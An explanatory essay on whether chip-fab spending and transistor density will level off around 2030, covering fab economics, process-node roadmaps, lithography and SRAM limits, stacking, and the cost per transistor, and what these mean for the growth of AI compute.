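# Whether investment in chip factories will level off around 2030, and what that would mean for AI compute

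## How fab spending turns into AI compute, and what could level off

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips made in factories called fabs. The computing power available for AI has grown quickly in the 2020s, partly because chips have improved and partly because companies have bought many more of them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Better chips and more chips both depend on fabs. A new fab may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to Fortune (2026).

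Some engineers and forecasters think this growth will become hard to sustain around 2030. Chipmakers may run out of cost-effective ways to fit more transistors on a chip, and they may stop increasing their spending on fabs. An investment plateau is a period in which yearly capital spending on fabs stops growing after inflation, though it may stay high. Capital spending, or capex, pays for buildings and equipment that last several years. How much a plateau would matter for AI depends on how fab spending turns into computing power.

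### What a fab makes

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors wired into circuits. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips hold data. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 needs both logic and memory. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside the logic, because the arithmetic stalls when data arrives too slowly. The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it can do per second.

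Fabs make many chips at once on wafers, which at the leading edge are silicon discs 300 mm across. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develops the chemical, and etches away the material it no longer covers. The fab repeats this with new masks and materials, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds trillions of transistors with layers of metal wiring above them. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and encases the good ones. The yield is the percentage of dies that work.

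Manufacturers bring out this technology in generations called process nodes, with names such as N3 or "3-nanometre". The number used to be the length of the transistor's gate, but today it is only a name. Each generation used to shorten the gate by about 30 percent, which halved the area a transistor took up (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), as *Transistor Advances* explains. Manufacturers produce several nodes at the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 3 percent of its wafer revenue from 2-nanometre wafers, 30 percent from 3-nanometre and 33 percent from 5-nanometre (TSMC, 2026).

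AI chips have mostly not used the newest node. Smartphones and PCs adopted the 3-nanometre node, N3, from 2023, but the main AI chip families are converging on it only in 2026 (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell generation still uses a 5-nanometre-family process. The leading-edge wafers that matter for AI in 2024 and 2025 are therefore those of the 5- and 3-nanometre families combined.

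### From capital spending to installed compute

The chain from fab spending to AI compute begins with chipmakers' budgets, above all that of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips that other companies design. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025) puts TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing in 2024 at 90 percent. Its leading-edge rivals, Samsung and Intel, both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

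Fab spending first pays for a building with a clean room, then for the machines inside it. The most complex of these machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. TSMC (2025) told investors that about 70 percent of that year's capital budget would go to advanced process technologies, and the rest to specialty chips, packaging, testing and mask making. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade to a fab takes about two years, so a change in spending takes time to affect wafer output.

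Once the fab is running, it fills orders from chip designers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips and have TSMC make them. The HBM comes from separate fabs run by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and TSMC joins it to the logic in a single package. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In its supply estimates, Epoch AI assumes that it takes about ten weeks to turn a finished logic wafer into a chip and sell it. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that build data centres on the largest scale.

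Installed AI compute is the total speed of all AI chips in service, including those made in earlier years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* approximates it by adding up chip deliveries in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The total includes chips not yet switched on and doesn't subtract retired ones. While growth stays this fast, retirements hardly affect the total, because the last two years of shipments make up most of it.

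The essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* spreads the cost of TSMC's fabs over five years and calculates that in 2025 Nvidia would turn about $6 billion of that spending into $200 billion of revenue. Spending on AI chips could therefore multiply for some years without a matching rise in fab spending, because the industry had already built a lot of capacity for phones and PCs.

### Moore's law was about cost

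Moore's law was originally a claim about cost, though people usually quote it as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but with too many, defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number at any given time is in between, and in 1965 it was about 50.

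Moore observed that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, and the cost of making a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised the pace to a doubling about every two years, because engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from using space on the chip more cleverly.

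Moore's law combined two trends, more transistors per chip and cheaper transistors, and for decades people had little reason to distinguish them. But the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that the cost per transistor levelled off around 2012, while density kept rising.

### An identity for new AI compute

Three quantities determine how much AI compute the world adds in a year:

*new AI compute per year = leading-edge wafer area made × share used for AI × FLOP/s per unit area*

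Fab spending mainly affects the first term. Bidding between AI chip designers and other buyers of leading-edge wafers, especially phone makers, determines the second. The third is the computing power engineers can get from each square millimetre of wafer, which depends on transistor density, chip design, yield and the precision of the arithmetic. Lowering precision has helped a lot, because halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but Epoch AI judges that designers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025.

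The third term includes yield because defective dies provide no compute. Epoch AI converts wafers to chips by multiplying the number of dies on a wafer by the fraction that pass testing, typically 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, and by the fraction that survive packaging. A wafer with room for 60 large dies, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent would give about 40 usable chips.

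The terms multiply, so their growth factors do too. For example, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a factor of 1.5. The share going to the four big American designers of AI chips rose from about 7 to about 10 percent, a factor of 1.4. Those designers therefore got a little over twice as many wafers. Epoch AI estimates that new AI compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, which implies that FLOP/s per unit area grew by a factor of about 1.25.

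That last figure is a remainder, so it includes the errors in all the others. For instance, a separate Epoch AI estimate puts the 2025 share at 12 percent. Still, most of that year's growth seems to have come from making more silicon and using a larger share of it for AI, with better silicon contributing noticeably less.

AI's share of leading-edge chip output cannot keep growing indefinitely, because it cannot pass 100 percent. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, counting the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. Once AI takes nearly all leading-edge output, further growth in AI compute has to come from more wafer area or more FLOP/s per unit area.

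The identity also assumes that memory and packaging keep up. They barely did in 2025, when the same four designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI. Making more logic dies adds no AI compute without memory to put beside them.

### Four things that "plateau" can mean

Talk of a plateau in chips can refer to any of these:

1. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, stops rising.
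2. Density per dollar or per joule stops rising, so that the same money or energy no longer supports more transistors.
3. Yearly spending on fabs stops rising.
4. Installed AI compute stops rising.

It is tempting to read the list as a row of dominoes, but none of these has to knock over the next.

Transistors could keep getting cheaper even if density stopped rising, because wafers could cost less to process and more of the dies on them could work. Raising the yield from 50 to 85 percent, for example, cuts the silicon cost of a good die by about 40 percent. The first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues, and more customers chose a less dense version that needs far fewer EUV layers and so costs less. Energy use can also improve at constant density, for example when designers put memory closer to logic so that data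 travels a shorter distance. These gains eventually run out, since yield, for instance, can't exceed 100 percent. If density stops rising, the cost per transistor is therefore more likely to stop falling later on.

Fab spending doesn't have to stop growing when cost per transistor stops falling, either. According to the Stanford account, transistors stopped getting much cheaper around 2012, yet TSMC's capital spending reached a record in 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to go far higher in 2026. Stalled transistor costs can even increase fab spending if demand is strong enough, because a buyer who wants twice the computing and can't count on cheaper transistors has to pay for more wafers, and making those takes more fabs.

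AI compute can grow quickly even if fab spending is flat. A fab keeps producing for years after its owner has paid for it, so a constant budget adds capacity every year as long as it exceeds the cost of replacing old equipment. AI's share of the wafers can also rise, and so can FLOP/s per unit area. For example, Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. AI compute grew several-fold in between.

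Another cushion is that installed compute accumulates, so the total would keep rising after chip deliveries leveled off, until retirements caught up with them. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute tripled in 2025. If it started that year at 1 unit, it ended at 3, with 2 units added. If additions then stayed at 2 units a year and no chips retired, the total would reach 5, 7 and 9 over the next three years, growing by 67, 40 and 29 percent. That would be a severe and immediate slowdown from the 200 percent growth of 2025.

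### Why 2030

The date rests on two arguments, one about engineering and one about money. Industry roadmaps put the end of planar shrinking (making transistors smaller while they lie side by side on the silicon) in the late 2020s. Paolo Gargini, chair of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), predicted that photolithography would reach its limits around 2029, according to the magazine Asterisk. Nesov (2025) argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding for AI cannot keep up its pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Both dates are uncertain. IRDS (2016) projected that shrinking would saturate around 2024, and a 2026 roadmap from the research centre imec places a new node around 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware. Nesov's date depends on how much AI earns, though the strain on funding is already visible. In June 2026, Epoch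 AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

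## How much denser transistors can get

Forecasts that shrinking will end around 2030 mostly concern a few lengths on the chip, such as the distance between neighbouring transistors. Density also depends on how engineers arrange the transistors and wires, and better arrangements account for a growing share of each node's gain. Density can therefore keep rising for a while after those lengths stop shrinking, though it is already rising much more slowly than before 2020.

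### The lengths that matter

In a transistor, current flows from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate, an electrode on the channel, turns the current on and off. The gate length is roughly the distance from source to drain, and for decades it was the most important dimension because transistors with shorter gates switch faster.

How closely transistors can sit now depends on two distances rather than on gate length, as the journalist Samuel Moore describes in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020). The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in the densest wiring. Multiplying them gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up. At the 5-nanometre node, the roadmap body IRDS put the gate pitch at 48 nm and the metal pitch at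 36 nm, both far larger than the node's name suggests.

Chip designers mostly work with standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do a simple logical operation, rather than placing single transistors. The cells in a set share one height, which engineers measure in tracks, or the number of parallel wires that fit across the cell. Gate pitch times cell height is therefore a common proxy for logic density. Taking one track out of a six-track cell raises density by a fifth without printing finer features.

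### Why they are hard to shrink

A transistor's gate controls current by applying an electric field to the channel. When the source and drain are too close together, their fields also reach into the channel, and current leaks through when the transistor is supposed to be off. At a few nanometres, electrons also tunnel through the barrier, a quantum effect that better gates can't remove. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projected that gate length would level off at about 12 nm, because the gate's control weakens as it gets shorter, and that gate pitch would level off at about 38 nm. The pitch has to fit the gate, about 14 nm of electrical contact, and the insulation between them. A narrower contact has more resistance, and thinner insulation adds stray capacitance, which slows the transistor.

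Wires have become even harder to shrink than transistors, according to *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024). A copper wire's resistance rises steeply once the wire is less than 100 nm wide, and the narrowest wires are now well below 20 nm. One cause is the lining that keeps copper out of the surrounding insulator. The lining doesn't get thinner in proportion to the wire, so copper makes up less of the width. Electrons also scatter more often off the surfaces of a narrow wire. Moving wires closer together can also cause the insulator between them to break down over time.

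Lithography sets a third limit. The standard formula for the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a single exposure can print is

*half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA*

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the optics collect light. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so today's machines, with an NA of 0.33, could in theory print a half-pitch as small as about 10 nm, but in practice they reach about 13 nm. High-NA machines raise the NA to 0.55, which lowers the theoretical limit to about 6 nm. Imec and ASML have used one to print 9.5 nm lines in a single exposure, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Imec patterns first logic and DRAM transistors using High-NA litho tools*.

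Fabs can print finer lines than the formula allows by splitting one layer into two or more interleaved exposures. The roadmap's lithography specialists concluded that EUV machines already in use could print the finest lines on the roadmap this way, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. The limit on resolution is therefore mainly one of cost, since every extra exposure adds steps. Random variation also adds to the cost. IRDS (2023) predicts that fabs will need ever larger doses of light to control it, which slows the machines down.

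### Memory cells have stopped shrinking first

A processor keeps the data it is about to use in SRAM, on-chip memory that takes six transistors per bit. SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometre node, according to Patel and Koch. Most ways to shrink logic cells don't help with SRAM, or SRAM designers used them long ago. For example, designers shortened logic cells by giving each transistor fewer fins, the upright strips of silicon that serve as channels, and reached a single fin at TSMC's N3. Dense SRAM had used single fins since Intel's 22-nanometre process. Fukuzaki dates the delay in SRAM scaling to 2018 in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*.

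TSMC advertises 22 percent more SRAM density for N2 than for N3E, an earlier 3-nanometre process. But Patel and Koch point out that most of the gain comes from the circuits around the memory cells, and those circuits take up little of the area of a large cache.

Slow progress in SRAM limits how much denser the whole chip can get. TSMC quotes chip density for a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. If logic became twice as dense and the rest stayed the same, the chip would need 75 percent of its old area, so its density would rise by only a third. Even infinitely dense logic would only double the chip's density, because the other half of the chip would not shrink.

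### What engineers are doing about it

Up to the 3-nanometre node, most leading chips used FinFETs, transistors whose gate covers three sides of a fin. Thinner fins would give the gate better control, but etching makes their width vary by about 0.6 nm (one standard deviation). Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys told the journalist Dave Lammers that fabs therefore can't aim for fins thinner than about 5.5 nm, because some would come out thin enough to collapse. Gate-all-around transistors replace the fin with horizontal sheets of silicon and put the gate on every side of them. Fabs grow the sheets instead of etching them to thickness, which cuts the variation to under 0.2 nm. The better control allows a slightly shorter gate, and SRAM cells also get a one-time reduction in size. TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors with its N2 node, and Intel with its 18A node.

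The next remedy is to move the power wires to the back of the wafer. In a conventional chip, power reaches the transistors through the same stack of more than 15 metal layers that carries the signals, and wide power rails take up part of every cell. With backside power delivery, a fab builds the transistors and signal wires, flips and thins the wafer, and adds the power wiring on the other side. Patel and Koch describe two versions that chipmakers are putting into production. Intel's PowerVia runs a tall, thin connection past each transistor, which still takes some room in the cell. TSMC and Samsung connect to the transistor from directly below. In theory, that shrinks a six-track cell to 4.5 or even 4 tracks, but it requires much more precise alignment, and total layer counts rise by up to 20 percent.

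The first products with backside power will get only part of its benefit. TSMC's A16, which adds backside power to N2-generation transistors, offers 7 to 10 percent more chip density than N2P, the enhanced version of N2. Patel and Koch suggest that TSMC accepted a smaller gain so that customers could reuse their N2 designs. A16 has also been delayed from 2026 to 2027. As of 2024, Samsung planned to introduce backside power in 2027 with a node called SF2Z, reducing area by 7 percent.

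Chipmakers disagree about High-NA lithography. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, while none of TSMC's nodes through 2029 require it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The industry roadmap had once put the move in 2025. TSMC is holding off because of the price, which suggests that High-NA mostly reduces the number of exposures for now. Its successor, "hyper-NA", might come in the 2030s, but IRDS warned in 2023 that it could work less well than multiple exposures with existing machines. Chipmakers may also have no shorter wavelength to move to. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, reported that whether EUV was the last one was a prominent question at that year's main lithography conference.

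Logic cells contain two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. TSMC has built a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at a gate pitch of 48 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest. SemiWiki expected CFETs around 2029, but Imec now expects them around 2033. SemiWiki also thought they would nearly halve the size of SRAM cells, a far larger reduction than any other remedy offers.

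Channels only a few atoms thick could eventually allow shorter gates, because a gate controls a very thin channel more easily. Intel (2023) presented prototypes made from materials called transition metal dichalcogenides and said these materials offer a route to gate lengths below 10 nm. Imec's long-range plans don't include them in products until the 2040s, according to Wccftech's *Sub 1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034*.

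### What the roadmaps add up to

TSMC's A14 node, due in 2028, will fit 1.23 times as much logic into a given area as N2, or 1.2 times as much of TSMC's standard mix of circuits. TSMC (2026) announced that A13 will follow in 2029 and save another 6 percent of area by shrinking A14's dimensions uniformly by 3 percent, which lets customers keep their designs. A12, also due in 2029, will combine A14's transistors with backside power for AI chips, but TSMC has given no density figure for it. The 1.23-times gain over the three years from N2 to A14 is about 7 percent a year, and at that rate density doubles in ten years.

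Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm. Its basic footprint is therefore about a quarter larger than imec's figure for the 2-nanometre class. Patel and Koch likewise put its density closer to that of rival 3-nanometre processes.

Imec's roadmap extends furthest into the future. The dates, pitches and heights below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, except the N2 date, which comes from TSMC. The last column is the inverse of pitch times height, relative to N2.

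| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.25 |

Gate pitch stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, so density can increase in those years only through shorter cells. Over the whole period density would double every seven or eight years. This is a research centre's plan for what might be possible, and the 2038 node depends on forms of CFET that nobody manufactures yet.

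imec expects CFETs, which stack one transistor on top of another, to increase density by only 22 percent from A10 to A7. That is about what A14 gains over N2 without any stacking, and well short of the doubling given in Sarah Constantin's 2023 article in Asterisk. Stacking doesn't double density because the lower transistor needs a deep contact to reach it, and the wires between cells also take up space.

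### The case for an end near 2030

Constantin argued that two separate physical limits left less than a decade of shrinking. First, smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and once that energy is close to the energy of random thermal motion, they turn on and off by themselves. She cited a 2015 estimate that this happens at gate lengths of 4 to 5 nm and expected the industry to get there by 2030. Second, lithography would reach its own limit in about 2029, a date she took from Paolo Gargini.

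The thermal argument gives the wrong date. The IRDS projects that gate length will level off at about 12 nm, so the industry won't reach 4 or 5 nm by 2030 or soon after. A date of 2030 would make sense if gates were as short as the node names suggest. But leakage stops gates from shrinking before heat would, so her conclusion about shrinking still holds, though for a different reason. The 2020 roadmap projected that the main dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028 and that no further shrinking in two dimensions would be possible after 2031.

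Gargini's date also doesn't cover gains from stacking. When he gave it to Samuel Moore in 2020, he immediately added that "the way forward is to stack." Constantin agreed, and estimated that packaging and 3D designs would increase density at least tenfold by 2030. That estimate now looks far too high, since TSMC's plans through 2029 would raise logic density to only about 1.3 times that of N2.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, reached a similar date from data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Its model explained nearly all the growth in speed with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores (small processing units that work in parallel). Epoch AI extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, which it put mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm, and each core reached a minimum number of transistors. The median dates for the two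 limits were 2030 and 2033, and the model projected that growth would end between 2027 and 2035.

The model used the node name as its "transistor size". Epoch AI defended this by showing that node names had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor fairly well, though it had few data points for FinFETs. But on Imec's roadmap, the A7 node reaches the model's hard floor of 0.7 nm only in name. It is due in 2033 with a gate pitch of 42 nm, and two denser nodes follow. The model also left out 3D designs, as Epoch AI acknowledged. The model's dates are a fair guess at when the node names used for conventional shrinking will reach the floor, but they are weak evidence about when density will stop rising.

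### A poor record of forecasts

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and most of them were too early. The lithography machines before EUV used 193 nm light, and fabs pushed them well past the limits engineers had expected.

The essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) relied mainly on this record to argue against the pessimists. Its pseudonymous author, Veedrac, plotted the densest chips of the previous 50 years and found that density had doubled about every 2.5 years with little deviation, despite several changes of technology and many claims that the trend was over. Veedrac also argued that physics leaves a lot of room for denser chips. Epoch AI summarised the estimate as a further 20- to 100-fold gain in density, depending on how well stacking works.

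The industry's own roadmap also has a poor record. A March 2017 article carried by Design & Reuse was headlined *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (CMOS is the standard technology for logic chips). The roadmap's 2020 edition moved the end to 2028, and the 2022 edition kept that date. A later edition delayed a half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033, as Veedrac noted in *The pace of progress 4 years later*.

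Forecasts of when gate pitch would stop shrinking were wrong partly because forecasters were too optimistic about how quickly fabs would progress. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) projected that gate pitch would shrink to 24 nm before it stopped in 2024. The 2020 edition put the stopping point at 38 nm, and imec's current roadmap has it at 42 nm for most of the 2030s. Actual chips are at 45 to 50 nm, well short of the original target, and the later targets are closer to what fabs had already achieved. This suggests that the end date slipped because progress was slow, rather than because engineers overcame the expected limit.

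Other milestones have slipped too. A previous imec roadmap, described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, placed A14 in 2027 and A10 in 2029, one to two years earlier than the current dates.

### Density since 2021

In a follow-up four years after the essay, Veedrac found that the densest chips were only about 35 percent denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. A doubling every 2.5 years would have made them about four times as dense as the M1. However, the M1 was above the trend when it came out, which makes the slowdown look worse than it was, and no 2-nanometre chips were on sale yet. Veedrac thought the evidence was compatible with both views but favoured the view that Moore's law was in trouble. Veedrac also admitted underestimating the problem with SRAM.

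The 2-nanometre generation won't close the gap. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025) reported that the gains TSMC promises for A14 are essentially the same as those for N2, and rightly took this as evidence against predictions that gains would end. But adding two such steps to the 35 percent would only roughly double density between 2020 and 2028, while the old trend would have increased it ninefold.

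Both sides were therefore partly wrong. Density is still rising, and TSMC has named nodes through 2029 that will raise it further. But the 50-year trend ended around 2020, well before the dates the pessimists gave. The drop from the old trend's 32 percent a year to 7 percent matters much more for the growth of AI compute than a further drop to zero would.

Even the more optimistic forecasts no longer show transistor density growing at its old pace. SemiWiki's forecast was based on CFETs arriving in 2029, and it put logic density at about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034, up from about 100 million at the 7-nanometre node in 2018. That is a doubling every five or six years.

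### Can stacking restore the old pace?

Transistor density can return to its old pace of growth only if manufacturers stack transistors in layers. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, is an encouraging precedent. When its cells became too small to work reliably, manufacturers began stacking them, and by 2020 they were selling chips with 96 layers. In an essay, Veedrac considered a stack of 100 layers of logic and found nothing in physics that rules it out.

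Flash, however, is unusually easy to stack. A manufacturer deposits many identical layers, then etches holes through all of them at once and fills them, so an extra layer costs relatively little. Each tier of logic has a different pattern and needs its own wiring. IRDS expected that building tiers of transistors with wiring between them would significantly raise the cost of a wafer and the number of masks, and make defects harder to control. One bad tier ruins the whole chip, so if 90 percent of chips survived the making of each tier, 81 percent would survive two tiers and 35 percent would survive ten. The heat used to make an upper tier can also damage the one below.

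Manufacturers already avoid some of these problems by making dies separately, testing them and then joining them. Constantin mentions two-layer processors from 2021 that had 40 percent more transistors in the same area, and TSMC plans to offer one A14 die stacked on another in 2029. TSMC is also making packages larger, and one planned for 2028 will hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM side by side.

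Joining dies shortens the distance data has to travel, which helps AI chips a lot, but it doesn't increase the number of transistors a fab gets from each wafer. Two stacked dies have twice as many transistors per square millimetre of package as one die, and they also use twice the wafer area. Of the kinds of stacking, only CFETs and tiers built on the same wafer raise the transistor count per wafer, and they add the most process steps.

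Heat limits every kind of stacking. IRDS forecast in 2020 that each node would cut chip area by 28 percent on average but the energy of each switching event by only 11 percent. At an unchanged clock speed, that raises the heat from each square millimetre by about 24 percent per node. Stacking makes the heat problem worse because more transistors share the same surface and the inner ones are further from the cooling. In the roadmap, the clock speed in 2034 could be 2.9 GHz with unlimited cooling, but only 0.8 GHz if heat per area were held constant.

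AI chips can tolerate slow clocks better than most chips because their work divides easily among many units running in parallel. Better cooling also helps, and imec expects future chips to need several kinds of it together. But once a chip reaches its heat limit, the number of operations it does per second in each square millimetre equals the power the cooling can remove from that area divided by the energy of one operation, regardless of how many transistors it has. Another tier of logic then adds speed only if it lowers the energy per operation, for example by letting all the transistors run at a lower voltage.

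## Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

Each new node fits more transistors on a wafer, but it also makes the wafer more expensive. For decades density rose much faster than the price of a wafer, so transistors got cheaper. Analysts date the end of that trend anywhere from 2011 to the mid-2020s, and few still expect a new node to cut the cost of a transistor by much. AI chips have still kept getting better value, because the silicon in their logic makes up only a few percent of their price.

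### What a transistor costs

The cost of a working transistor is

*cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (density × usable area × yield)*

The usable area is the part of the wafer that becomes dies. It excludes the rim, where only parts of dies fit, and the strips that the saw removes. For dies of a given size it hardly changes between nodes, so it cancels out of a comparison:

*new cost ÷ old cost = wafer cost ratio ÷ (density ratio × yield ratio)*

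The cost per transistor therefore rises once wafer cost grows by a larger factor than density times yield. The number of transistors per dollar peaks at the last node before that happens.

According to SemiWiki, the old rule of thumb was that a new node doubled the number of transistors on a wafer and made the wafer 15 percent more expensive. If yield stays the same, the cost per transistor falls by about 42 percent (1.15 ÷ 2 = 0.575). With a new node every two years, that cost falls 24 percent a year. James's *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the decline at 20 to 30 percent a year in the industry's first era.

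Yield matters most for AI chips, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, and about 64 such dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield is between 40 and 70 percent. At the same wafer price and transistor density, a good die costs about $440 if the yield is 60 percent and about $660 if it is 40 percent.

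### From N3 to N2

Commentators often illustrate the problem with TSMC's move from N3 to N2. They assume that the price of a wafer rises from $20,000 to $30,000 and that transistor density increases by 15 to 23 percent, which makes each transistor 22 to 30 percent more expensive. Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* (2026) used the larger density gain and described the result as the first such increase in 60 years.

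The 23 percent compares peak values for logic, which whole chips don't reach, so 15 percent is the safer input. Wafer prices are much less certain. Before N2 entered production, the consultancy International Business Strategies forecast a price of $30,000, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed supply-chain estimates of roughly $30,000 for N2 and $25,000 to $27,000 for N3. In *IEDM 2025*, Scotten Jones (2025) concluded from TSMC's financial results that the volume price of N3 was thousands of dollars below $20,000. He also thought $30,000 was too high for N2 at high volume.

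With 15 percent more density and equal yields, these prices give very different answers:

| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | $30,000 | −3% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | +4% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% |
| $18,000 | $30,000 | +45% |
| $18,000 | $25,000 | +21% |

The $25,000 for N2 in the last row is only an example of a price below $30,000. Yield could also change any of these results. If 60 percent of large dies worked at N2 and 70 percent at N3, the cost per transistor at N2 would rise another 17 percent.

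Part of the disagreement over N3 may come from timing. Scotten Jones wrote in February 2025 about prices since N3 entered production, while TrendForce's figures are from that October, and TSMC has been raising prices. But Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* still put N3 wafers at about $19,500 in July 2026, without naming a source. A company choosing between N3 and N2 needs current prices, and on TrendForce's figures it would pay about the same per transistor on either node. But if N3 wafers used to cost $18,000, a transistor on N2 costs 45 percent more than one on N3 did then.

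None of these results is close to the old saving of 42 percent, and A16 may be worse. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reported a rumour that A16 wafers will cost 50 percent more than N2 wafers. At that price, and with the 7 to 10 percent higher density that TSMC offers, each transistor would cost 36 to 40 percent more than on N2.

### The dispute over the turning point

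The earliest date commonly given for when transistors stopped getting cheaper is 2011. Constantin's article in Asterisk used an IBS series in which the cost per transistor reached its lowest point that year, at the 28-nanometre node, and then rose to $2.16 at 3 nanometres. The $2.16 must cover many transistors, because at that price for each one, a phone chip with 20 billion would cost $43 billion. IBS usually writes about the cost of gates, and a similar chart by Google's Milind Shah gave the cost of 100 million gates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. If IBS used the same unit, $2.16 would be about $5.40 per billion transistors, since a simple gate has four.

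Several other sources give nearly the same date, but they are not all independent. Shah found that costs had been flat or rising since 28 nanometres. Zvi Or-Bach, who ran a company developing 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking, had argued in 2014 that costs stopped falling at that node. His later article, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, relied on an IBS table for confirmation. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review adapted its chart, which levels off around 2012, from a 2019 talk by Qualcomm's Steve Mollenkopf, so the chart is weak evidence about the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes, which came later.

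IBS has changed its forecasts. In 2012 it projected that gates would cost more at the 20- and 16/14-nanometre nodes than before. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, Handel Jones (2015) then expected the 10-nanometre node to lower the cost. He also published an analysis in which costs stayed flat from 28 to 7 nanometres. The forum post *Handel Jones*, by witeken, quotes his explanation that density grew faster than wafer cost but yields got worse. With constant yield, he wrote, gates could still have become cheaper.

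The prices Apple paid suggest a much later turning point. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reported figures that Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, took from a supply-chain report. Between the A7 of 2013, at 28 nanometres, and the A18 Pro of 2024, at 3 nanometres, the wafer price rose 3.6-fold, from $5,000 to $18,000, while the number of transistors on the chip rose 20-fold, from 1 billion to 20 billion. If the two dies were the same size, the price per transistor fell by a factor of about 5.6 (20 ÷ 3.6). Apple's dies ranged from 80 to 125 mm², so the actual factor could be anywhere from 3.6 to nearly 9.

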